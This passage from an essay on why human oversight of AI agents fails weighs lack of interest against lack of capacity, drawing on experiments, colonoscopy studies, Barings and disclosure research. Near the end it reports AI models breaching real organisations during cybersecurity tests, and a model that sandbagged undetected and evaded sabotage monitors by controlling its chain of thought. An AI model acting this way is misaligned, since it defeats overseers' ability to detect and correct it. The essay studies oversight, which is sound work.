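The objection fails when spending more no longer improves detection. With an α of 0.1 and $100,000 at stake, the overseer would like to make about 14 times the full effort, which would cost about $700 and catch 75 per cent of errors. If they could hire enough reviewers who each had an independent chance of spotting the error, their incapacity would be just a matter of price. But reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things, and money can't add days before the supplier fails. At full effort,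 the share of errors caught is 1 − e^(−α), which doesn't depend on the stake or the cost.

At the opposite limit, the stake is zero or negative and α makes no difference. The first premise, that the two causes are distinct, is therefore true at the two extremes, where only one kind of remedy works, but this does not show that every failure has only one of the two causes.

The cost of checking also has to be compared with all the damage it prevents, rather than only the overseer's share. Suppose each error does $10,000 of damage, of which the overseer bears $1,000. With an α of 2 and a full check costing $50, the overseer does nothing, while someone who bore all the damage would make full effort and catch 86 per cent of errors. If α were 0.1, even someone who bore all the damage would not check, because the first bit of effort would prevent damage at a rate of only $20 per full check, less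 than the $50 cost.

The model also blurs the distinction because the stake in its simplified version includes the power to correct a problem, which belongs under capacity. In Huang and colleagues' full formula, what the worker gains by catching an error depends on their chance of getting the task right at the second attempt, minus the labour of redoing it. Suppose Martin knows that the bank will never release him from a guarantee once his agent has signed it. He gains nothing by finding a signed guarantee, even with $10 million at stake, so he may stop opening the reports. A right to cancel within seven days might help him, but a larger stake wouldn't, even though he looks uninterested.

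### How each cause can produce the other

Another objection is that, although the two causes are different, an overseer who at first lacks only interest or only capacity may soon lack both.

People with little interest don't build capacity. At the model's starting point, a tool that doubles α is worth about $1.60 per task to an overseer with $1,000 at stake, about $30 to one with $10,000 at stake, and nothing to one with no stake. A principal who does not care about errors therefore won't buy the tool, hire the auditor or train the staff, and may later say truthfully that nobody in the firm could have found the problem. The software company that let its spending on coding agents grow while the number of reviewers lagged behind may have been in this position. Huang and colleagues leave this effect out because they treat α as fixed when workers choose how much to check.

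Lack of capacity can also cause lack of interest, because people who can't follow what an agent does learn little by looking and so stop. In the model, a fall in α can push α*qB* below *c* even if the stake hasn't changed. The users who turned off uninformative permission prompts may be an example, and better prompts could have led them to look again.

Lack of time can have a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues limit workers' time, some who would have done the task by hand no longer can. Those who are also poor at checking delegate without checking.

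In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add the loss of skill, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on what Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI. Drafting hundreds of contracts herself had taught her to sense when a clause was missing, and she may eventually lose that ability.

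Mitchell and her co-authors also describe how the agent can make oversight worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. Tired overseers tend to approve confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, so training may teach the agent to produce more of both, which makes the next overseer's job harder. This can happen without any dishonesty, because an agent that answers every question truthfully might still write reports that give people fewer reasons to ask questions.

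They use the same reasoning against the view that better tools will solve the problem. Overseers need critical thinking to use explanations, and heavy use of AI may weaken it. An explanation can also be wrong, or lead the overseer to settle on an opinion too early. They accept that better tools are necessary but think organisations must also deal with fatigue and loss of skill. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and does not test whether overseeing agents has these effects.

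### Do doctors lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

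The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations (226 of 795) before the introduction of AI and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The study also compared different seasons and covered only one country. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could have been chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds direct evidence of lost skill only in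 this study and calls it an early signal.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

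| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the estimated change in the odds ranged from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. This range excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, and they may have been improving with practice, which could have hidden a loss.

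Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection held steady for three years after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. When researchers measured the doctors' unassisted work, those in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. They also cite a finding that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen with AI assistance, a habit that might carry over to days without it.

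If so, the Polish doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Romańczyk speculated that overreliance on AI explained part of the drop, according to Fortune (2025). But lack of interest isn't a good description either, because the doctors had as much reason as ever to look carefully on days without AI. A habit of looking less is closer to the failures of self-control that are hard to classify as either cause.

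Colonoscopy is also an imperfect guide to the oversight of agents. These doctors still performed every examination themselves, with or without help. Someone who delegates a whole job to an agent gets much less practice, and over several years might lose more skill than these studies could detect.

### Why the order matters

If skill does decay, the right remedy may depend on its timing. Suppose an overseer starts with an α of 4 and $1,000 at stake. The AI system errs 2 per cent of the time and a full check costs $50, so the overseer catches 37.5 per cent of errors. Now suppose, for illustration, that α falls by 10 per cent a month for lack of practice. In the fifth month it drops below 2.5, and the overseer stops checking.

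At the start, doubling the stake would have raised the share of errors caught to about 69 per cent. After 18 months, α is about 0.6 and doubling the stake has no effect. The overseer would need more than $4,000 at stake to look at all, and even full effort would catch only 45 per cent of errors. A larger stake could have prevented the failure at the start, but by now the failure is mostly due to a lack of capacity.

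The two causes remain distinct even if one leads to the other, just as debt and illness are different problems although each can bring on the other. But a remedy for one may not last if the other is left alone. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend that overseers regularly do the work without AI, as does the World Economic Forum's article. This might keep overseers' ability to check from decaying, but a principal who gains nothing from checking has no more reason to pay for practice than for a better tool.

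## How to tell which cause is at work

An overseer who starts with one problem may end up with both, so an organisation should find out which it faces before paying for a remedy. In *Analyzing Performance Problems* (1970), a book about when staff need training, Robert Mager and Peter Pipe suggested that managers ask whether an employee could do the job if their life depended on it. If the employee couldn't, they lack a skill and training may help. If they could, training is a waste, and the manager should look at what happens to people who do the job and to people who don't, because doing it properly may bring nothing but extra work.

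A manager can only guess whether a real employee is failing to oversee an AI because of a lack of interest or a lack of capacity. Researchers can learn more by changing people's stake in the outcome and their tools separately, then observing the effect of each change.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a firm's reviewers keep missing errors in an agent's work. The firm divides them at random into four groups. One group carries on as before, one gets a large reward for each error found, one gets a better tool for reading the agent's records, and one gets both.

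| Reward alone | Tool alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Does not help | Lack of interest |
| Does not help | Helps | Lack of capacity |
| Helps | Helps | Either remedy would do |
| Does not help | Does not help | Both causes, or a poor test |

The group given both the reward and the tool helps to interpret the last row. If only that group improves, the reviewers lacked both interest and capacity.

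The second row is less certain than it looks, because a better tool can also motivate reviewers who had only a small interest in checking. The firm should therefore measure effort as well as accuracy. If reviewers were already working hard before they got the tool, they probably lacked capacity. If they had barely opened the records, the tool probably made their small interest enough to get them checking. If a reward makes reviewers work longer without finding more errors, they probably lack capacity.

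A reviewer can also use a reward to add capacity. Ruth might spend it on an auditor, in which case her success would not show that she could read the contract herself. The firm has to decide whether it wants to know what reviewers can do alone or what they could do with help they arrange.

### Why a failed bonus proves little

A bonus that makes no difference may have been too small. In the model with both causes, the overseer with $1,000 at stake starts checking only when the stake passes $1,250, so adding $200 would have no effect but adding $1,000 would. A researcher who tried only $200 might wrongly conclude that the overseer was incapable.

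The reward also has to exceed what the overseer would lose by finding the problem. Martin would turn down $10,000 to investigate late payments that earn his fund $60,000 a year. The reward has to depend on the right behaviour too, since a reviewer who earns more for finishing quickly has no new reason to be careful.

A bonus that works is more informative than one that doesn't, because it shows that lack of interest caused at least some of the failure, provided the overseer had no outside help. The Claude Code experiment did not test a large reward for spotting the dangerous command, so it could not establish why most testers missed it.

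### Mazes, where both remedies worked

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied both what participants had at stake and the tools they were given. They wanted to explain overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had generally found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed human psychology. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task itself.

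Across five studies, 731 people worked out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the system's route, highlighted on the maze or written as a list of steps ("left, up, right"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

| Change | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
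|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route added | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted route added | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted route added | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| $0.50 per correct maze instead of $0.01 | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The paper does not state the units, but the estimates seem to be log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions for a cent a maze would accept about 28 per cent of them for fifty cents a maze. Adding a highlighted route to a hard maze would reduce an acceptance rate of 50 per cent to about 15 per cent.

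A written route was no better than none, presumably because following it was as tedious as solving the maze. But the 15 participants who saw a route that turned blue after it crossed a wall accepted none of the wrong suggestions. They received no bonus for accuracy, so ordinary pay gave them enough interest to reject an error they could see at a glance.

The last study measured how much people would pay to avoid effort. Participants could earn up to 100 credits for a maze without an explanation, or accept fewer credits to get one. They gave up about 19 more credits, worth about two cents, for a highlighted route than for a written one, which suggests that very little can change whether people check.

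These results fit the third row of the diagnostic table. Anyone patient enough can trace a path through a maze, so either a higher reward or an easier check can lead people to do it.

The study of pay by Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a high and a low bonus, each with and without a highlighted route. They analysed the effects of the bonus and the route separately, so they do not report whether the bonus helped people without a route as much as people with one. Each participant also did half the mazes at each bonus level. Some may have saved their effort for the fifty-cent mazes, which would exaggerate the effect of raising pay for a whole job.

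The task may also have been unusually favourable. The researchers had tried a similar experiment with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped early because the effects did not appear large. Many participants had skimmed the text for key words, so even the questions meant to be hard took little effort.

### Fact-checking, where a bonus made people slower

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a bonus on a more realistic task, judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Some participants did their own research, while others also got help from an AI fact-checker. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had little confidence and was right only about 60 per cent of the time.

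Participants earned an hourly rate. Those offered the bonus would receive another hour's pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were right.

| Help from the AI fact-checker | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | slightly lower |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. The bonus did not reduce overreliance either. Participants who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on the sentences it got wrong than participants with a bonus and no AI help.

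The bonus seemed to help in one respect. Among participants without AI help, those with a bonus were right on 67.1 per cent of the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, compared with 61.4 per cent for those without one. These participants never saw the fact-checker's verdict, so the difference is not evidence that money made them better at resisting bad advice. The sentences were harder for people as well as for the AI. The gain is only just statistically significant, and since overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, accuracy on the remaining sentences must have fallen slightly.

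People with the bonus took longer over each sentence but were little more accurate, which suggests a lack of capacity. Two other results support this. Showing people quoted evidence, without a bonus, raised accuracy by six points. In a later round, when participants had more practice, people without AI help were right 74.1 per cent of the time on the same sentences, up from 67.3 per cent. Practice and evidence therefore seem to have raised accuracy more than the bonus did, although the later participants may have differed in other ways.

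The bonus may still have been too weak to settle the question. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of reaching 80 per cent over 36 sentences, roughly the number a typical participant rated. Improving to 75 per cent raises that chance to about 29 per cent. The extra five points of accuracy would therefore be worth less than a fifth of an hour's pay on average. People who expected to fall far short, or to pass easily, had even less reason to try harder.

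The estimate is also imprecise. For people without AI help, the results are compatible with the bonus having any effect from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about eight. The experiment found no evidence of a large benefit, but it does not rule out a useful one.

### People who knew more than they used

Lack of interest is easier to diagnose when researchers know what people can do without AI. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

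In one of the five experiments, 843 people were randomly assigned to work with or without access to the AI system's answers. Some gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| AI available? | Money at stake? | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 32% | 28% |
| No | Yes | 41% | 27% |
| Yes | No | 2% | 11% |
| Yes | Yes | 8% | 16% |

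Because people were assigned to groups at random, those with the AI would presumably have got about 28 per cent of the answers right without it. They got only 11 per cent, so ignorance of films cannot explain the difference. Offering money closed five points of this 17-point gap and reduced how often people consulted the AI, from 5.3 times out of six to 4.5. In another experiment, which displayed the AI's answer automatically, offering money raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for people without AI.

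Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" to use their own judgement. Participants' improvement when offered money partly supports this, because payment can't make people use knowledge they don't have. But knowing something about a film is different from knowing when the AI is wrong about it. Participants who were unsure of their own memory may have been unable to tell that the AI's confident answer was worse than their own.

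A larger stake might not fix this. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, people with access to the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. Someone who believes an answer has a 73.5 per cent chance of being right expects to gain 4.7 cents by giving it, while declining pays nothing. If the gain and loss were $100 each, the expected gain from answering would be $47. Higher stakes would help only if they made people doubt the AI enough to check it, or if fear of losing $100 made them cautious despite the expected gain.

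The experiments do not show how people managed to override the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may reflect outside help. They also tested only an AI that was nearly always wrong, and people have a much better reason to accept the work of one that is usually right.

### Paying for the wrong thing

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why the form of a reward matters as well as its size. They start with a person who can either accept an AI system's answer or make the effort to solve the task. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

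*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ/(γ + β)

Here *P*(AI) and *P*(H) are the chances that the AI and the human are right, λ is the burden of the human's effort, and γ + β is how much better off the human is being right than wrong. Suppose γ + β is 6 pence and the burden of effort is equivalent to losing 0.6 pence. The human will then accept the AI's answer even if their own would be up to ten percentage points more likely to be right. If γ + β rises to 60 pence, the margin shrinks to one point. With very high stakes, people who know how accurate they and the AI are will choose whichever is more accurate, and any remaining errors are due to lack of capacity.

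In their experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or classify the image themselves. Every payment scheme had the same maximum, £1.80:

- The standard scheme paid 6 pence for each right answer.
- The flat bonus paid 3 pence for each right answer and another 3 pence if the participant had chosen to classify the image themselves.
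- The targeted bonus paid 3 pence for each right answer and another 6 pence for classifying an image correctly themselves, but only when the AI had low confidence.

| Scheme | Accepted the AI's answer directly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% |

With either bonus, people accepted the AI's answer much less often, but their accuracy hardly changed. Under the flat bonus, participants often chose to classify an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer. Sometimes they must have agreed with it, but several wrote that they did this to collect the bonus. A researcher who measured only how often people accepted the AI's answers would have concluded that the flat bonus had worked.

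Holstein and colleagues report a more useful effect on images that people classify better than the AI does. On these images, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent. They describe both this gain and the one-point overall gain as statistically significant, but their weighted tests probably overstate the evidence. With 60 people in each group, a gain as small as the overall one would normally produce a test statistic of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. The fall in direct acceptance is still large enough to be convincing.

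Participants offered the targeted bonus found the work more demanding and completed about 24 images on average, compared with 25 under the standard scheme and 27 under the flat bonus.

### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation for the different results is that extra effort helps more in some tasks than in others. Someone who traces a maze for another minute will probably find the wall that the route crosses, but someone who spends another minute on a disputed fact may find two sources that disagree and still not know which to believe. Payment can get people to spend the extra minute on either task, but it leads to the right answer more reliably in the maze.

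The tools also differed: a mistake in a highlighted route is visible in the route itself, while the fact-checker's reasoning supports its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. Participants also had different reasons to try, apart from any bonus. Jain and colleagues had already told theirs why fact-checking mattered and asked them to put quality ahead of quantity, so these participants may have been less indifferent to begin with, leaving less for the bonus to change. In the maze study, people on the lower rate earned only one cent for each correct answer.

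Extra effort can strengthen a mistaken belief. People tend to favour evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), and Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who evaluate an AI system may start by assuming it is competent, because someone is paying them to evaluate it. Online research left their participants more confident even in wrong answers, so a reward that led people to do more of it could increase confidence without improving accuracy. Recchia and colleagues also noted that scalable oversight experiments had used financial incentives without much study of whether the incentives worked.

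One could still object that all these rewards were small. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested much larger ones in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, an experiment with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The students faced problems that people often get wrong, such as questions with an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Some received no reward for accuracy, some could earn a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn a hundred times as much, which was more than a month's income.

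The students offered the very large reward spent about 40 per cent longer on the problems, but their accuracy improved only slightly or not at all. It improved most on questions where they had to resist an intuitive answer. They evidently cared about the money, so lack of interest cannot explain most of their remaining errors, and this is the pattern a lack of capacity should produce.

The experiment did not involve AI, and its problems were chosen because they mislead people. Some oversight involves similarly misleading problems, but much of it doesn't. Martin only needs to open a report he already knows how to read to find the guarantee, with no reasoning error to overcome. Large rewards should help much more with work people have skipped than with work they have tried and got wrong.

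### Diagnosing Barings after the fact

After oversight has failed, it is too late to test whether paying the overseers more would have led them to find the problem. An investigator can still check whether anyone with access to the same records and a strong reason to look found it.

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, who ran its futures trading in Singapore, lost £827 million. The Board of Banking Supervision's inquiry (1995) found that he had hidden losses in a secret account while reporting large profits. He also falsified records and forged documents. A faithful agent would have disclosed the losses when asked, so Leeson's deception was an obstacle for Barings that Ruth and Martin did not face.

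But some of the checks that would have exposed Leeson did not depend on his honesty. Barings' London office sent its Singapore office hundreds of millions of pounds for deposits on trades without properly matching the payments to the trades. In 1994, the bank's own auditors warned that Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it, and they recommended separating the two jobs. Barings had not effectively done so when it collapsed.

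Barings' failure to catch Nick Leeson's deception in time suggests a lack of interest. Matching payments to trades is ordinary bookkeeping, and the auditors had already identified the danger. When the bank sent a settlements specialist to Singapore in February 1995, he discovered within weeks that the accounts did not add up. This was too late to save the bank, but it shows that a capable person could find the problem despite the deception. Managers also had little reason to question the reported profits, especially as profits helped determine their bonuses.

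Lack of capacity also contributed. The inquiry found that senior managers did not properly understand the business. Leeson was supposed to be making low-risk trades that exploited small price differences between exchanges, and someone who knew the market well should have doubted that such trades could earn so much. Managers were confused about who was responsible for him, so each could assume that someone else was watching. A larger bonus for finding losses might have led some managers to check the payments, but it would not by itself have taught the others how futures trading worked.

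### Anthropic's evaluations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some of which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The misconfiguration helps explain how the models could reach real targets, but not why up to three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure.

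Several explanations fit these facts, and the dates alone are not enough to choose between them. Staff may have lacked the capacity to spot the breaches, either because they couldn't tell real organisations from simulated ones in the logs or because there were too many logs to read. They may have been able to recognise the breaches but had little reason to examine evaluations that seemed to be running normally. Or someone may have noticed earlier, and the company may have spent the time since then investigating and informing the organisations.

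It is also unclear how closely the models resembled faithful agents. A model told to break into a target may attack a real organisation because it believes the organisation is part of the test. It would then be following its instructions as it understood them, and an honest report of its actions might contain no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Rereading the old logs could help identify the cause, but only if the readers did not know what had happened, because a breach is much easier to spot once someone knows there is one. An investigator could mix the logs with records of harmless evaluations and give them to qualified staff who had not heard about the incident, with the same tools and time that the original overseers had. The investigator would offer half of the readers a large reward for each breach they found. If only the rewarded readers found the breaches, the original failure was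 probably due to lack of interest. If both groups worked hard and missed them, it was probably due to lack of capacity. If both groups found them easily, perhaps nobody had been assigned to read the logs.

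## What interpretability and reporting tools repair

A clearer log would not have helped Anthropic find the breaches sooner if nobody had the job of reading it, but an automatic alarm might have. Premise (2) of the argument about remedies holds that all tools that explain or report an agent's actions raise only capacity. Whether this is true depends on which step of oversight a tool serves and how much it leaves for a person to do.

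### Tools for each step

Six kinds of tool each serve one or more steps of oversight.

| Tool | Step it serves | What it does | What someone must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Having a record | Creates information | Open it, understand it, judge it and act |
| Plain-language summary | Understanding | Makes information cheaper to understand | Read it, judge it and act |
| Explanation of a single decision | Understanding and judging | Creates information, makes it cheaper to understand, or neither | Read it, decide whether to believe it and act |
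| Reading of a model's written reasoning or internal states | Having a record | Creates information about why the agent acted | Interpret it, judge it and act |
| Monitor that flags | Looking | Removes the need to look until there is an alarm | Respond to the alarm |
| Monitor that blocks | Looking, judging and acting | Removes the need to look when the agent acts | Install it and keep it on |

In the version of the story where the agent reported only that it had "arranged supply finance for the group", a log would have preserved the contracts, but Ruth would have had several hundred documents to read. A summary could have explained the guarantee in one sentence that she would have understood: if this supplier fails, your whole group must pay. But an agent that had not recognised the danger might have left the guarantee out.

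Explanations are harder to classify. An explanation that gives the agent's actual reason for choosing a supplier adds information the log lacks, while one that restates a contract in simpler words only saves effort. An explanation may do neither if the model composes a plausible reason after making the choice.

A monitor is a second program, often an AI model, that examines what the agent does. If it only flags a dangerous contract, Martin may find out after the bank has his signature. Blocking the contract also solves the problem of having no power to intervene later.

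### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a monitor can read this text for signs of trouble. Its monitorability is how well a reader can tell from it what the model is doing. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI later found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which was reassuring because it means they cannot easily keep evidence out of them.

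OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the company's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

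These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reports that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags are good evidence of better behaviour only if the monitors would still notice misbehaviour.

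A faithful agent would not try to evade a monitor, so these tests mostly concern a different danger. Ruth could still be worse off if models wrote down less of what led to a decision, because even an honest record would contain fewer of the agent's reasons.

Internal states are the numbers a model computes between receiving its input and producing its output. Researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, partly because what they learn would not depend on what the model writes. OpenAI concludes from the Astra results that developers need ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought. With such methods, Ruth could eventually learn why her agent chose one supplier over four others, which she cannot learn from any log of its actions. Someone would still have to turn the numbers into a statement she could understand, and Martin would have no more reason to read that statement than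 he has to read his weekly reports.

### Reports that nobody opens

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish annual reports, which anyone can download free from EDGAR, a government website. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) examined the site's records from 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average listed company's report only 28.4 times immediately after its publication. The median company's report received nine requests on the day it came out, according to a passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018). Companies without publicly traded shares received nearly as many requests as those with them, which would be surprising if people read the reports to decide which shares to buy.

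The count misses investors who get the information from company websites, Yahoo Finance or Bloomberg, as Li and Sun point out in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*. A few readers may also be enough, because if a handful of analysts study a report and trade on it, the share price will reflect what they found, and small investors can benefit without reading anything. Martin cannot rely on other readers because only he receives his agent's reports.

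The downloads do not show why so few people look. Annual reports are long and technical, so some investors may have given up because they could not follow them. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) surveyed research on laws that require a business or professional to inform people before they make a decision, and found evidence of both lack of interest and lack of capacity.

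Online contracts look like a case of lack of interest. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study in which about one person in a thousand opened the terms before agreeing to them. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words. In a less formal test, a website put a clause in its software licence promising $1,000 to a user who responded. The first person claimed the money after four months and 3,000 downloads. Nobody knew about the reward until they had read the clause, so the test does not show that a reward cannot get people to read.

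Patients' misunderstanding of cancer trials looks more like a lack of capacity. In one study, patients deciding whether to join a trial took their time, consulted other sources and had help from family or friends. They had urgent reasons to understand the decision, yet many did not realise that nobody had shown the experimental treatment to be the best for their cancer. In another study, researchers explained to patients how health plans paid their doctors, first by post and then in telephone calls with simple quizzes. Most patients still answered no more than half the questions correctly.

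Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler forms will help much. Technical words pack complicated ideas into a small space, so replacing them with plain ones makes a document longer. They also describe an accumulation problem. Their fictional consumer reads every disclosure he meets, from the warning on his toaster to the terms of a newspaper's website, and has little time left for anything else. He cannot understand many of them, but their number would be a problem even if he could. An owner who receives a clear weekly report from each of ten agents might have the same difficulty.

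Ben-Shahar (2014) goes further in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, claiming that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". His own evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. He and Schneider had earlier described nutrition labels as relatively successful. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after labels became compulsory, although tastes may have been changing anyway, and people who cut down on one fatty food often ate more of another. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, Bubb treats the best design for disclosure as an open question. Nutrition labels are short, always look the same, and are in front of shoppers while they choose what to buy. An agent's report could copy these advantages.

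Disclosure can also work without readers if it changes the behaviour of whoever must disclose. A hospital may improve its care because it expects a public grade, even if few patients look the grade up. It may also start avoiding very sick patients, as one study in Ben-Shahar and Schneider's survey found. A faithful agent has no reputation to protect and behaves the same way whether or not anyone will read its report, so a report that Martin leaves unopened does him no good.

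### When people look and still miss the mistake

Even people who look at an explanation may not benefit from it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. Some also saw how the model calculated the predictions, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom.

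This formula gave absurd results for unusual apartments. For example, it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. The formula showed the cause of the mistake, but in three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who saw only the result.

The most likely explanation is that the formula used up their attention. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula then made no difference. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates and essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

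Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, so a more accurate estimate earned them nothing extra. Low interest may explain why people corrected the model so little, but not why those who saw the formula did worse, because both groups received the same pay. A tool that adds information can therefore reduce an overseer's ability to notice a problem, at least when the overseer has limited attention.

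Later experiments have mostly found that explanations make people accept more advice without making them better at spotting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time gave them a verdict based on photographs and technical details. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw the separate verdicts the system reached from the photographs alone and from the details alone.

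| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Combined verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Each addition led people to accept more of the correct advice. Explanations had no clear effect on how often people overrode wrong advice, while the separate verdicts made them override it less often. People found agreement between the two verdicts persuasive, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the system was right. When the verdicts disagreed, people took no more care than usual.

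Overall accuracy rose from 61.8 per cent with neither addition to 66.9 per cent with both, but participants would have scored 75 per cent by accepting every verdict. Mishra and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee, so their results do not show how well people with a strong reason to find mistakes could use the same explanations.

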